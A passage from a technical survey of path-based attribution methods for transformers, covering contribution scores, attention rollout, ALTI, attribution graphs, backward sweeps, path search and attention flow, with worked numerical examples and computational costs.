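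One comparison isolates the edge score by testing proximity against vector length, with the L2 norm and the same way of combining layers in both. Proximity had higher comprehensiveness for all three models on all four datasets. For BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.300 with proximity and 0.134 with vector length on short review sentences, 0.286 and 0.148 on longer film reviews, and 0.374 and 0.273 on verb agreement. Proximity also did better on the opposite test, which keeps only the top tokens and checks whether the answer stays the same. Switching from the L2 to the L1 norm improved comprehensiveness in 11 of the 12 cases, mostly by a small amount.

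The full method also beat the gradient methods, scoring 0.317 for BERT on the short sentences compared with 0.223 for integrated gradients. But ALTI stops at the model's last layer and ignores the classifier on top, so unlike gradient methods, it can't give separate explanations for a positive and a negative prediction.

Mohebbi and colleagues chose a task in which they knew the right answer. They took 4,276 sentences in which a single cue word determines the grammatical form of a hidden word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". They used half the sentences for further training and half for testing. A good score should pick out the cue word, since a model has to use it to answer correctly. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Vector length did clearly better than raw attention, but adding the residual connection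 and normalisation undid the gain. Value Zeroing scored highest.

They then trained a simple classifier on each of BERT's layers to predict whether the cue word was singular or plural. If a score correctly identifies the layers that use the cue, the classifier should do better at those layers. The correlation between score and classifier performance was 0.65 for Value Zeroing, 0.52 for vector length, 0.10 for raw attention and −0.01 for ALTI's score within single layers. With only 12 layers to compare, the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 doesn't mean much.

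In a third test, they blanked out each word in turn and compared the drop in the correct answer's probability with the scores combined over all layers. Value Zeroing again had the highest correlation, at 0.26, ahead of vector length at 0.19 and ALTI at 0.17. Its correlation rose to 0.31 after the model was trained further on the task, so even the best score agreed only loosely with the effect of removing a word. Each team also designed the tests its own method won, and none of these models generates text.

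### A comparison on larger models

Kervadec and colleagues compared scoring functions in a 2026 study of ten decoder models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the edges chosen by each score, set the rest to zero, and measured how far the model's predicted probabilities shifted from those of the full model. A better score gives a smaller shift for the same number of edges kept. They tested the L1 share against the L2 norm, proximity and cosine similarity, which measures an edge's direction relative to the node and ignores its length.

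Scores based on magnitude did better than those based on alignment with the node, and the L1 share matched or beat every alternative. The paper reports this as curves, without figures for the differences. It concludes that the size of an update is a better guide than its direction to whether the model needs it.

This looks like the opposite of the ALTI result, where proximity easily beat length, but the test was different. Dropping an edge changes a node by exactly that edge's vector, whichever way the vector points. The L1 norm of the error at a node can't exceed the total L1 norm of the edges dropped there, so keeping the largest edges minimizes this limit. In the three-edge example, dropping z₁ moves the node by three units and dropping z₂ moves it by two, yet proximity would drop z₁ first. This may largely explain why magnitude did well in a test of how closely a pruned graph reproduces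 the output.

The proximity score in this comparison also differs from ALTI's, which sets negative values to zero. Kervadec and colleagues instead add the absolute value of the lowest value to every edge before dividing by the total, which in the example turns 1, 2 and −1 into 2, 3 and 0. The order stays the same, but an edge that carries nothing now gets a positive score. If the node also had 97 empty edges, they would together get 95% of the total, leaving z₂ with 3% instead of two thirds. Their search compares edges from different nodes, and real nodes have thousands of nearly empty attention edges, so the change could have put proximity at a serious disadvantage.

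Yu and Xia's experiments with two music models are separate evidence that unshifted proximity scores can identify edges that matter. The models had to name the root of the chord that resolves a harmonic progression. For each piece, Yu and Xia followed the highest scores back from the prediction to select fewer than 6% of the edges between different tokens. Setting the attention weights on those edges to zero removed most of the models' ability to name the chord, while removing the same number of random edges left the predictions almost unchanged. They didn't repeat the experiment with the L1 share, so the two scores still haven't been compared directly.

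## Adding up influence over all paths

A contribution score covers a single edge, but a token's influence on the output depends on every path from the token to the output. Multiplying the matrices of contribution scores adds up the influence over all these paths without listing them.

### Why a matrix product is a sum over paths

Expanding (I + A₂)(I + A₁) for the two-layer model gave one term per path. By the distributive law, multiplying the brackets without expanding them gives the total over all paths.

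The law also works on token positions inside a matrix product. Let A₁ now contain the scores of the edges in the first layer, with a row for each target position and a column for each source position, and let A₂ do the same for the second layer. The entry of their product in row i and column j is

(A₂A₁)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (A₂)ᵢₖ (A₁)ₖⱼ

Each term is the score of one path, which starts at token j, passes through position k after the first layer and ends at position i. With L layers, each entry of A_L … A₂A₁ is a sum over every choice of the L − 1 positions in between. For 32 layers and 100 tokens that can all attend to one another, each entry is a sum over 10⁶² paths, but computing it takes only 31 matrix multiplications. Squaring the matrix of counts in the earlier three-token example worked because it also summed over every position in between.

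Methods for adding up influence all rely on this law and differ mainly in what they multiply.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, multiplied attention weights. Their method, attention rollout, averages the weights over the heads in each layer to get a matrix W, then mixes in the identity matrix to represent the residual connection:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

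Attention rollout treats each entry in a layer's matrix as the proportion of information that passes along an edge. Multiplying the entries along a path gives the proportion that arrives by that path. Multiplying all the layers' matrices together gives the sum of these proportions over all paths between each pair of positions.

The entries are never negative and each row sums to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) describes the product as the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now. In this chain, a walker starts at the output position in the last layer and moves down towards the input. At each layer, the walker stays at the same position with probability 1/2, and otherwise jumps to a token chosen with probability equal to its attention weight. A token's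 rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that token.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model they had trained to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with an "unknown" symbol and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with importance was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, raw attention did better, at 0.69 against 0.32. No paths have built up yet in that layer, and rollout differs from raw attention only by the half weight it gives to the residual connection. Rollout did much worse on a DistilBERT model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, where the correlations with input gradients were all below 0.15 for both raw attention and rollout.

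Neither model had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder, rollout would be biased towards the start of the prompt. Suppose a decoder reads three tokens and every token spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can see. After one layer, rollout at the third position assigns 2/3 to the third token and 1/6 to each of the other two. After 12 layers, it assigns 94% to the first token and less than 1% to the third. This happens because the first token can attend only to itself, so a path traced back through the layers stays there once it reaches it. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before using rollout on decoders.

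Rollout also leaves out the MLPs and the matrices that heads apply to the vectors they move. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the scores as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

### ALTI

ALTI, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, keeps the multiplication but replaces each layer's matrix with one that contains measured contributions. Row i of the matrix C for a layer holds the proximity shares of all the tokens in token i's new vector, and the product

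R = C_L … C₂C₁

gives each input token's share in each final vector. Every row of R sums to 1, because every row of each C does.

Replacing the fixed half with a measured share makes a large difference in a deep model. If a token contributes 0.9 of its own new vector in each of 12 layers, the path that always stays at the token's position has a weight of 0.9¹², or about 0.28. With a share of 0.5 per layer, the weight would be about 0.0002.

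Multiplying shares assumes that later components use all parts of a node's vector in equal proportion. Suppose token a adds (1, 0) to a node and token b adds (0, 1), so each has a share of one half. If the next head's matrix uses only the first entry, everything the head passes on came from a, but ALTI would still attribute half of it to b. To attribute influence correctly, a method has to keep the vectors until the end instead of reducing each edge to a single number.

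### The backward pass through a frozen model

A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, keeps the vectors. It starts from an output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to find how the output changes with each earlier value. The matrix of derivatives that connects the residual stream at two points is called a Jacobian. A frozen model without active nonlinearities is linear, so the Jacobian describes the effect of a change of any size.

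Ameisen and colleagues use this to compute the edges of their attribution graphs, whose nodes are mostly learned features. Their backward pass holds the attention weights, the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs constant, so derivatives travel only through attention heads and residual connections. At each layer, a path p either skips the attention block, which multiplies the vector by the identity, or goes through a head, which multiplies it by aₕ(i, j) Wₕ. Multiplying all the steps on the path gives a matrix πₚ, and the Jacobian is the exact sum

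J = Σₚ πₚ

over all paths between the two points. The terms keep their signs and directions, so paths with opposite effects cancel.

The weight of the edge from one feature to another is the source feature's activation times the effect of one unit of that activation on the target. To find this unit effect, the method applies J to the vector that the source feature writes, then takes the dot product of the result with the vector that the target feature reads. If the source feature writes to several layers, the method sums one such term for each layer.

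In a model with the shape of GPT-2 small, an edge from a feature in the first MLP to a feature in the last MLP would add up influence over about 1.8 trillion sequences of attention heads, not counting differences in token position. One backward pass from the target feature computes all of its incoming edges.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply the same method to FLUX.1, an image generator, in *DifFRACT*. They show that a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its input, apart from a constant from biases and similar fixed terms. They then drop very small edges, so the sum is no longer exact. Over 86 graphs, the median discrepancy was 6.5% for features that process the image and 4.2% for features that process the text prompt.

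Each edge covers only the paths that reach the target without going through another feature. An early feature can also act through a chain of later ones, so calculating its full influence requires another sum, over paths in the graph of features.

### From edges to total influence

In a graph of features, edges can skip any number of layers, so it is easier to put them all in one matrix A than in a separate matrix for each layer. The entry in row v and column u is the score of the edge from u to v, or zero if there is no edge.

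Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, use a matrix like this to locate the features behind a fact they want to edit. They explain its powers one at a time. An entry of A² adds up the paths with two edges, which pass through one node on the way, and an entry of A³ adds up the paths with three edges. The influence over paths of every length is therefore

B = A + A² + A³ + …

This series has only finitely many nonzero terms. Every edge leads from an earlier point in the computation to a later one, so no path can visit a node twice. A path in a graph with n nodes therefore has at most n − 1 edges, so Aⁿ and all higher powers are zero.

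If the longest path has K edges, then

(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + Aᴷ) = I − Aᴷ⁺¹ = I

because all the terms in between cancel and Aᴷ⁺¹ is zero. The second bracket is therefore the inverse of I − A. It equals B plus the identity, so

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Mathematicians call such a sum of powers a Neumann series. In general, it converges only if the matrix's entries are small enough, and Liu and colleagues assume this in their proof. The assumption is unnecessary for a graph without cycles, because the series ends however large the entries are. They note in their appendix that A has this property, and their algorithm computes B by repeated multiplication instead of taking an inverse.

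### A small example

An example graph has two tokens (a and b), three middle nodes (m1, m2 and m3) and an output (o). Its edges have the following contributions.

| Node | Incoming edges |
|---|---|
| o | 0.6 from m1, 0.3 from m2, 0.1 from m3 |
| m1 | 0.9 from a, 0.1 from b |
| m2 | 0.2 from a, 0.8 from b |
| m3 | 0.5 from b, 0.5 from m1 |

Seven paths lead from a token to the output. The weight of each is the product of its edges.

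| Path | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| a → m1 → o | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| b → m2 → o | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| a → m2 → o | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |
| b → m1 → o | 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.06 |
| b → m3 → o | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| a → m1 → m3 → o | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.045 |
| b → m1 → m3 → o | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.005 |

The three paths from a add up to 0.645 and the four paths from b add up to 0.355, for a total of 1. The four paths through m1 add up to 0.65.

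The powers of A give the same totals, separated by the number of edges in the path. The table shows the row for o. A⁴ is zero because no path has more than three edges.

| Influence on o | a | b | m1 | m2 | m3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A² | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| A³ | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.645 | 0.355 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

To get only this row of B, there is no need to multiply or invert whole matrices. A backward sweep starts by giving the output an influence of 1. It then works back through the graph, and at each node it multiplies every outgoing edge by the influence of the node that the edge enters and adds up the results:

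```
m3:  0.1 × 1                             = 0.1
m2:  0.3 × 1                             = 0.3
m1:  0.6 × 1    + 0.5 × 0.1              = 0.65
a:   0.9 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.3              = 0.645
b:   0.1 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1  = 0.355
```

The sweep has to finish m3 before m1, because part of m1's influence goes through m3. It uses each of the nine edges once. By the time it reaches node a, it has combined the two routes from m1 to the output into 0.65, so it multiplies by 0.9 once instead of once per route. This saves almost no work in a graph this small, but in a deep model it avoids listing the paths.

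Paths here that share an edge divide its contribution between them, so adding up the paths doesn't count the edge twice. For example, the edge from m1 to o contributes 0.6. It is on the path from a, which has weight 0.54, and the path from b, which has weight 0.06, and these weights add up to 0.6.

Overlap does cause a problem in attention flow, the other method that Abnar and Zuidema propose. It treats each weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe, so a path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge. In the example, a → m1 → o could carry 0.6 and b → m1 → o could carry 0.1, but together they would exceed the capacity of the edge they share. Attention flow therefore uses a maximum-flow algorithm, rather than adding up path weights, to find how much could pass between the output and one token without exceeding any capacity. For the example this gives 0.9 for a and 0.5 for b. These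 values aren't shares of a total, because the algorithm calculates each token's flow as if no other token were using the graph.

In the verb experiment, attention flow and rollout correlated about equally with word importance at the last layer (0.70 and 0.71), but attention flow correlated more strongly at the third layer (0.70 against 0.51). So there are useful ways to combine attention weights besides adding up products, though adding up products is the one that splits an output into parts.

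### Absolute values and normalised edges

The example was easy because all its edges are positive and each node's incoming edges sum to 1. The raw edges of an attribution graph have neither property. Before computing B, Ameisen and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same node. When the graph has several possible output tokens, they weight each one by the probability the model gave it. Mazur and colleagues normalise edges in the same way, with a single feature as the target. Both teams use the influence scores to decide what to prune.

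One reason for normalising is that multiplying raw scores along a path gives the wrong effect. Suppose a token supplies all of a feature's activation of 4, and the feature adds 8 to a logit. The token's effect through that feature is 8, but multiplying the two edges gives 4 × 8 = 32. The second edge already includes the feature's activation, so multiplying by the first counts it again. Dividing the first edge by the feature's total of 4 makes it 1, and the product becomes 8.

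Liu and colleagues multiply raw scores that include the source's activation, so their sum over longer paths, as they define it, gives extra weight to intermediate features with activations above 1. The chain rule would not add this weight.

Edges can be normalised without taking absolute values. If a node has incoming edges of +10, −10 and +2, dividing by their total of 2 gives signed shares of 5, −5 and 1. These correctly describe how the edges combine to produce the node's value, but their absolute values add up to 11. If every node along a three-edge path had incoming edges like these, the absolute path weights could add up to 11³, or 1,331, while the signed weights still added up to 1. A total closer to zero would make the shares even larger, and a small error in one edge could then change the result a great deal. With absolute values, the shares are 10/22, 10/22 and 2/22, and no product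 of such shares can exceed 1.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) shows what can happen without these steps. Its method, CAGE, traces influence through a graph of the sentences in a prompt and the sentences the model generated. When the researchers kept the edges non-negative but didn't normalise them, the values exploded and only one generated sentence appeared important. When they also allowed negative edges, repeated changes of sign erased the influence of key prompt sentences. The explosion is clearly a defect, but the erasure may not be, because opposing effects may really cancel. Whether a score should show that depends on what the researcher wants to know.

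### Net effect and traffic

A signed sum over all paths from a source to the output gives the source's net effect in the frozen model. A sum of absolute values gives the total strength of those paths, whether they raise or lower the output, which we might call traffic.

Suppose the earlier node with edges of +10, −10 and +2 is the output. One source, s, fully determines the two nodes behind the +10 and the −10, and another source, t, determines the node behind the +2. The net effect of s is 0, and the net effect of t is 2. Measured by traffic, s gets 20/22 of the influence, or 91%, and t gets 9%. Yet in the frozen graph, removing s would leave the output unchanged, while removing t would reduce it to zero.

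Normalised influence can therefore rank a node highly even if its effects cancel. Oskin ranked components by their signed direct effect on the logit, and suggests ranking them by signed influence over all paths as a next step. Oskin also points out that signed contributions along different paths add up in a locally linear model.

A researcher who wants to understand the mechanism may still prefer traffic. Each node between s and the output has an effect of 10, so a graph without them would omit most of the computation. The cancellation also depends on both routes keeping their strength. If a change to the prompt switched off the node on the −10 route, s would have an effect of 10.

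Even so, an attribution graph's influence scores miss influence that cancels within an edge. Each edge is a signed sum over routes through attention heads, so opposing routes cancel before the calculation takes absolute values. Mazur and colleagues allow more cancellation by merging the copies of a feature at different positions and adding up their signed edges. A feature that helps the target in one part of an image and hurts it in another may end up with a small edge. They merge the copies only after building the graph, so that such features don't drop out of the search, and they keep a map of where each feature was active.

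The signed sum over active paths and the traffic can also be computed together. *Playing the network backward* (2026) does this for networks of ReLU neurons by keeping separate positive and negative totals for each neuron. A connection with a positive weight adds positive to positive and negative to negative, while one with a negative weight swaps them. Subtracting the negative total from the positive one at the end gives the signed sum, and adding them gives the traffic. For s, both the positive and negative totals would be 10.

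Experiments by Ameisen and colleagues suggest that influence over all paths is a useful guide to which features matter in a real model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how far the model's predicted probabilities shifted. Influence over all paths predicted the shift better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. They also measured how much removing one feature changed the others, and the size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph.

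Part of that agreement is almost guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues note that when attention is frozen, an intervention on a feature will nearly always confirm its direct edges, because the graph gets those edges from the same weights. Comparing the effects of longer chains is the real test. Mazur and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 to 0.69 when they removed features from the original image model, depending on how much of the graph they computed.

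Neither result settles whether traffic or net effect is the better score. Ameisen and colleagues didn't include a signed sum over paths among the scores they compared, and both teams measured only the size of each change, not its direction.

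## What it costs to avoid listing the paths

A backward sweep avoids listing the exponentially many paths, but it needs a scored graph, and producing one can take far more time and memory than the sweep. The sweep also returns only totals, so finding out which paths produced them takes further work.

### Time

Suppose a prompt has n tokens, the model has L layers, and each layer's scores form an n × n matrix. Every token's influence on one output position is given by a single row of the product of these matrices. Multiplying a row by one layer's matrix takes n² multiplications, so finding that row takes about L n². Finding the influence on every position requires multiplying full matrices, which takes about L n³ by the standard method. With 32 layers and 100 tokens, the single row takes about 320,000 multiplications and the full product takes about 32 million. With 1,000 tokens, the row takes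 about 32 million and the full product about 32 billion.

In a graph whose edges skip layers, a researcher can either invert I − A or sweep backwards. Inverting a dense matrix for N nodes takes on the order of N³ operations, while the sweep takes one multiplication and one addition per edge. With 5,000 nodes, N³ is 125 billion. A graph without cycles has at most N(N − 1)/2 edges, or about 12.5 million, so the sweep takes roughly 10,000 times less computation. But the inverse gives the influence of every node on every other node, and most of the saving disappears if a researcher needs all of that. One sweep can cover several output tokens by starting from all of them.

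Building an attribution graph takes much more computation than sweeping it. One backward pass finds all the edges into one feature, so a full graph needs a pass for every active feature. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position, so a 50-token prompt would need about 5,000 passes. In a model the size of Llama 2-7B, a pass from the last layer to the first multiplies by about a billion attention parameters at each position it covers. Even at a single position, that is more than 80 times the work of the whole sweep. Someone also has to train the features first, but the same set can be used for any number of prompts.

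### Memory

Storing the vectors on the edges takes far more space than storing their scores. The 32-layer graph for 100 tokens has 5,022,103 edges, and in Llama 2-7B each one carries a vector of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the vectors would take up

5,022,103 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 41 GB

which is about three times the size of the model's own weights. The scores would take up 10 MB. A program can therefore form each vector, score it and discard it. If it works through one layer at a time, it needs about 1.3 GB for the vectors. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, all the vectors together would take up 4 TB and the scores 1 GB.

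Scoring edges by length takes fewer measurements than there are edges, because all of a head's edges from one source token carry the same transformed vector, multiplied by different attention weights. A program can measure that vector once and multiply its length by each weight, which takes about 100,000 measurements instead of 5 million. Scoring by proximity doesn't allow this saving, because it compares each edge's vector with the node that the edge enters.

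Memory can still run out. Kervadec and colleagues discarded texts that caused errors, such as running out of memory or producing invalid numbers, and kept at least 4,250 of the 5,000 texts for each model. If longer texts failed more often, their results are biased towards shorter ones.

### Different paths with the same totals

A total shows how much of a token's influence reaches the output but not which paths it took. For example, two graphs each have two tokens (a and b), two middle nodes (r and s) and an output (o). In both, o gets 0.6 from r and 0.4 from s. In the first graph, r gets 0.5 from each token and s gets everything from b. In the second, r gets everything from b, while s gets 0.75 from a and 0.25 from b.

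| Path | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| a → r → o | 0.3 | 0 |
| a → s → o | 0 | 0.3 |
| b → r → o | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| b → s → o | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A backward sweep gives the same values for both graphs: 0.3 for a, 0.7 for b, 0.6 for r and 0.4 for s. But a's influence goes entirely through r in the first graph and entirely through s in the second. Removing r would therefore cut a off from the output in the first graph but leave its influence unchanged in the second.

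Keeping the edges as well as the totals tells these two graphs apart, but it isn't always enough. Multiplying shares, as ALTI does, ignores which part of a node each later node reads. If one later node reads only what came from a and another reads only what came from b, there are two real paths, but the edge scores give four. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) scores paths in networks that process graphs such as molecules. It notes that path scores contain all the information in scores for sets of edges and also show how the prediction used the successive layers.

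Measuring how spread out the paths are takes less computation. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2023) does this with entropy, which is low when a few paths dominate and high when many paths contribute similar amounts. In the example, the entropy is 1.57 bits for the first graph and 1.30 for the second, where one path carries 0.6 of the total. The paper's algorithm calculates entropy in a backward sweep, so the amount of computation still grows only in proportion to the number of edges.

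### Finding the strongest paths

The same sweep can find the strongest single path if it keeps only the best route from each node to the output, rather than the sum of all routes, and records which edge that route used. In the first graph, b can reach the output through r with a score of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 or through s with a score of 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the sweep keeps 0.4. Following the largest edge back from the output would lead to r and miss this path.

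This is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. It works because the best route from a node to the output stays the best whatever comes before that node. Programs usually add the logarithms of the scores instead of multiplying the scores themselves:

log(w₁ × w₂ × … × wₖ) = log w₁ + log w₂ + … + log wₖ

Adding the logarithms of the edge scores, instead of multiplying the scores, keeps the paths in the same order and avoids rounding very small products to zero. A path in the 32-layer graph has 64 edges, so if each edge scored 0.01, the product would be 10⁻¹²⁸, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. Zero has no logarithm, but an edge with a score of zero can't be on a useful path.

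Du and colleagues used such a sweep on BERT as it chose between singular and plural verbs. Their graph followed gradients through the whole model, including the attention weights. In the last attention layer, most of the gradient passed through the keys of the subject's tokens. A frozen graph would miss this because it has no edges for keys. Earlier researchers had listed 40,000 paths one by one in a two-layer LSTM, an older type of language model. For BERT, they had to use an approximation that could miss the strongest path.

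To find the k strongest paths, the sweep can keep the k best routes at each node instead of one. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, use a method that doesn't require choosing k in advance. After finding the strongest path, they group all the others by the layer where they first depart from it. They find the best path in each group, and the best of these is the second strongest overall. They then split its group in the same way to find the third, and so on. The searches reuse stored results, so with one score for each pair of tokens in each layer, the first path takes about L n² steps and each further path at most about L² n. For L = 32 layers and n = 100 tokens, that is about 320,000 steps for the first path and at most about 100,000 for each further one.

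Negative scores break the method because two negative edges multiply to a positive score, so a path that looks worst halfway along may turn out to be the best. Xiong and colleagues therefore rank paths by absolute value and then keep the positive ones. With the scoring settings they recommend for this, more than half of the top paths were positive, so they typically had to find fewer than twice as many paths as they wanted.

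The strongest path also depends on what counts as a node. Suppose 32 heads each carry 0.02 from one token to another, and a single head carries 0.3 from a third token. The single head is the strongest edge, but the 32 heads together carry 0.64. With one number per edge, a researcher can add up the heads before searching. When each edge is a matrix acting on a vector, as in the frozen model, the search has to find the token route with the largest total, summed over everything that happens inside the route. The sweep can then no longer keep only the best path to each node. Xiong and colleagues find exact answers for paths through individual neurons but only approximate ones for paths through whole nodes, though they report negligible error in their experiments.

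### Best-first search

Another way to find strong paths is to build them outwards from the output, always extending the unfinished path with the highest score. If no edge scores above 1, extending a path can't raise its score, so the first path to reach a token is the strongest, the next is the second strongest, and so on. In the first example graph, the search starts with r at 0.6 and s at 0.4. Extending r gives two paths with scores of 0.3. The search then extends s and reaches b, completing the strongest path with a score of 0.4.

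In a deep model, the search may have to store a very large number of unfinished paths. A preliminary sweep from the tokens upwards solves this by recording the best score of any route from a token to each node. Multiplying that score by the score of the unfinished path gives the best score the path could end with. In the example, this would be 0.3 for r and 0.4 for s, so the search would try s first and never extend r.

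Kervadec and colleagues use best-first search to collect edges rather than paths. They start from the last token in the last layer and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that enters a node they have already reached. Scoring the edges takes only one run of the model. But each score is a share of the node the edge enters, so the search can add an edge with a large share of an unimportant node before one with a smaller share of an important node. In the first example graph, the search would add the edge from r to o, then both edges into r, and only then the edge from s that the strongest path uses.

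### Testing paths in GPT-2 small

All these searches rank paths by multiplying edge scores, but a path can have no effect as a whole even if every edge in it has one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, illustrate this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he didn't survive because of the boulder. They therefore look for whole paths in GPT-2 small, using interventions instead of scores.

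They first split each layer into 29 parts that add up exactly to its output. One part is the residual connection, 12 are the attention heads, one is the MLP acting on the residual stream alone, and 12 are the MLP acting on each head's output alone. Two more correct for the MLP's nonlinearity, and the last contains the biases. In the earlier example of a ReLU neuron with inputs of 3 and −2, the two heads' parts would be 3 and 0, and the correction, which belongs to no single head, would be −2.

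Next they prune the graph separately for each text. They set one edge to zero, run the model again, and leave the edge out if the most likely next token stays the same. Their algorithm tests every edge between 25 of the parts in one layer and the same 25 in each later layer, which takes 66 × 625 = 41,250 runs of the model per text.

The last step is to find paths that appear only when the model needs a particular skill. For "Generate a question with a", the model predicts "question" by repeating what followed the earlier "a", a skill called induction. Chen and colleagues also prune the graph for "Generate a question with the" and for "a" alone. They score each path by the fraction of samples in which it survives pruning for the original text but not for either altered text, and keep those above a threshold. With three texts per sample and more than 10,000 samples, the full procedure would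 take over a billion runs.

This gave 325 paths for copying information from the previous token, 466 for induction, and between 537 and 622 for each of four tasks that required following examples in the prompt. Apart from the final layer, which all the skills shared, the main nodes for the previous-token skill were in the first three layers and those for induction were in the first seven. The nodes for following examples were spread over almost the whole model.

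Chen and colleagues tested the selected paths by removing them from the pruned graphs of 500 samples per skill. The model then produced its original token at most 1% of the time, compared with 18% to 30% when they removed 500 random paths instead. They take this as evidence that the selected paths are responsible for the skills. However, removing the paths of any one skill brought every other skill down to 8% or less, so the test doesn't show that the paths are specific to a skill. Removing just 50 random paths lowered the rate to between 46% and 62%. Some of this sensitivity to removal is expected, because pruning had kept only the edges whose removal changed the answer.

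They also report an overlap of 0.74 between the induction and previous-token paths, compared with 0.05 to 0.19 for three methods that select edges. They take this to mean that 74% of the induction paths also belong to the previous-token skill, as one would expect if induction builds on that skill. But 74% of the 466 induction paths is 345, and they found only 325 previous-token paths. The overlap must therefore measure something other than whole paths shared between these two sets, so it is weaker evidence that one skill contains the other.

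### Maximum flow

Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's alternative to rollout, treats edge weights as capacities and finds the maximum flow between a token and the output. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) defines this formally: the flow into each node must equal the flow out, except at the start and the end.

In the first example graph, b can send 0.5 through r and 0.4 through s, for a flow of 0.9. In the second, it can send 0.6 through r and 0.25 through s, for a flow of 0.85. Attention flow can therefore differ between graphs that have the same sums over paths, but like those sums, it doesn't show which paths matter.

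Attention flow is slow to compute because the routes share limited capacity. A classic algorithm finds a route with room to spare, fills it up to the limit of its narrowest edge, and looks for another. Later routes may have to undo part of an earlier choice, so a single sweep isn't enough. The algorithm also has to start again for each input token. Abnar and Zuidema give operation counts on the order of L n² for rollout and L² n⁴ for attention flow. For 32 layers and 100 tokens, those are 320,000 and about 100 billion. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 16. According to *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025), the best recent algorithms take time almost proportional to the number of edges, but long inputs can still take a lot of computation.

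*FlowPrune* (2025) speeds up attention flow by first removing insignificant attention edges and layers that contribute little to the flow. In tests on the language model LLaMA and on LLaVA, which also takes images, the results showed "high agreement" with the original method, both in absolute and relative error and in which tokens were identified as influential. The abstract gives no figures for the error or the speed-up. If the running time grows with the square of the number of edges, as in Abnar and Zuidema's estimate, keeping a tenth of the edges would make the calculation about 100 times faster.

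FlowPrune relies on a theorem that the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of edges whose removal would cut the start off from the end. For b in the first graph, that set consists of the edge from b to r, with capacity 0.5, and the edge from s to o, with capacity 0.4. Deleting an edge therefore can't reduce the flow by more than that edge's capacity, so deleting 1,000 edges with a capacity of 0.0001 each could lower a token's flow by at most 0.1.

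## Which path lengths carry the contribution

Most of GPT-2 small's heads-only paths go through 11 or 12 heads, but these paths don't necessarily carry most of the contribution. If a head supplies only a small share of each node, every extra head weakens a path, and this can outweigh the greater number of long paths. A small change to the backward sweep can measure how much each length contributes.

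### Sorting contributions by length

Multiplying the score of every non-residual edge by a variable z turns a layer's matrix of scores into R + zA, where R holds the residual edges and A holds the others. The product of the layers' matrices is then a polynomial in z. A path's score has one factor of z for each component the path goes through, so the coefficient of zˡ is the total contribution of all paths of length l. Setting z to 1 gives the ordinary sum over all paths.

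For example, suppose the residual connection carries 0.9 of every node in the first layer and 0.6 in the second. The shares are the same at every position, so we can multiply numbers instead of matrices:

(0.6 + 0.4z)(0.9 + 0.1z) = 0.54 + 0.42z + 0.04z²

Paths that skip both layers carry 54% of the contribution, paths through one layer carry 42%, and paths through both carry 4%. The mean path length, weighted by contribution, is 0.42 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.5, which is also the sum of the two non-residual shares, 0.1 and 0.4.

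To measure the contribution of each path length in a real model, a program stores a list of totals at each node, one per length, instead of a single total. When it follows a residual edge, it multiplies the list by the edge's score. When it follows any other edge, it also moves every entry up by one length. With L attention layers, the list has at most L + 1 entries, so the sweep takes at most about L + 1 times as much work as it would with single totals.

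### Twelve layers with an 80 percent residual share

Now take 12 attention layers, ignore the MLPs, and assume that the residual connection carries 80% of every node. The polynomial is (0.8 + 0.2z)¹², and paths of length l carry

C(12, l) × 0.2ˡ × 0.8¹²⁻ˡ

of the contribution. The table compares this with GPT-2 small's heads-only paths, which also run through 12 layers.

| Path length | Share of paths | Share of contribution |
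|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.9% |
| 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 20.6% |
| 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 28.3% |
| 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 23.6% |
| 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.3% |
| 5 to 10 | 23% | 7.3% |
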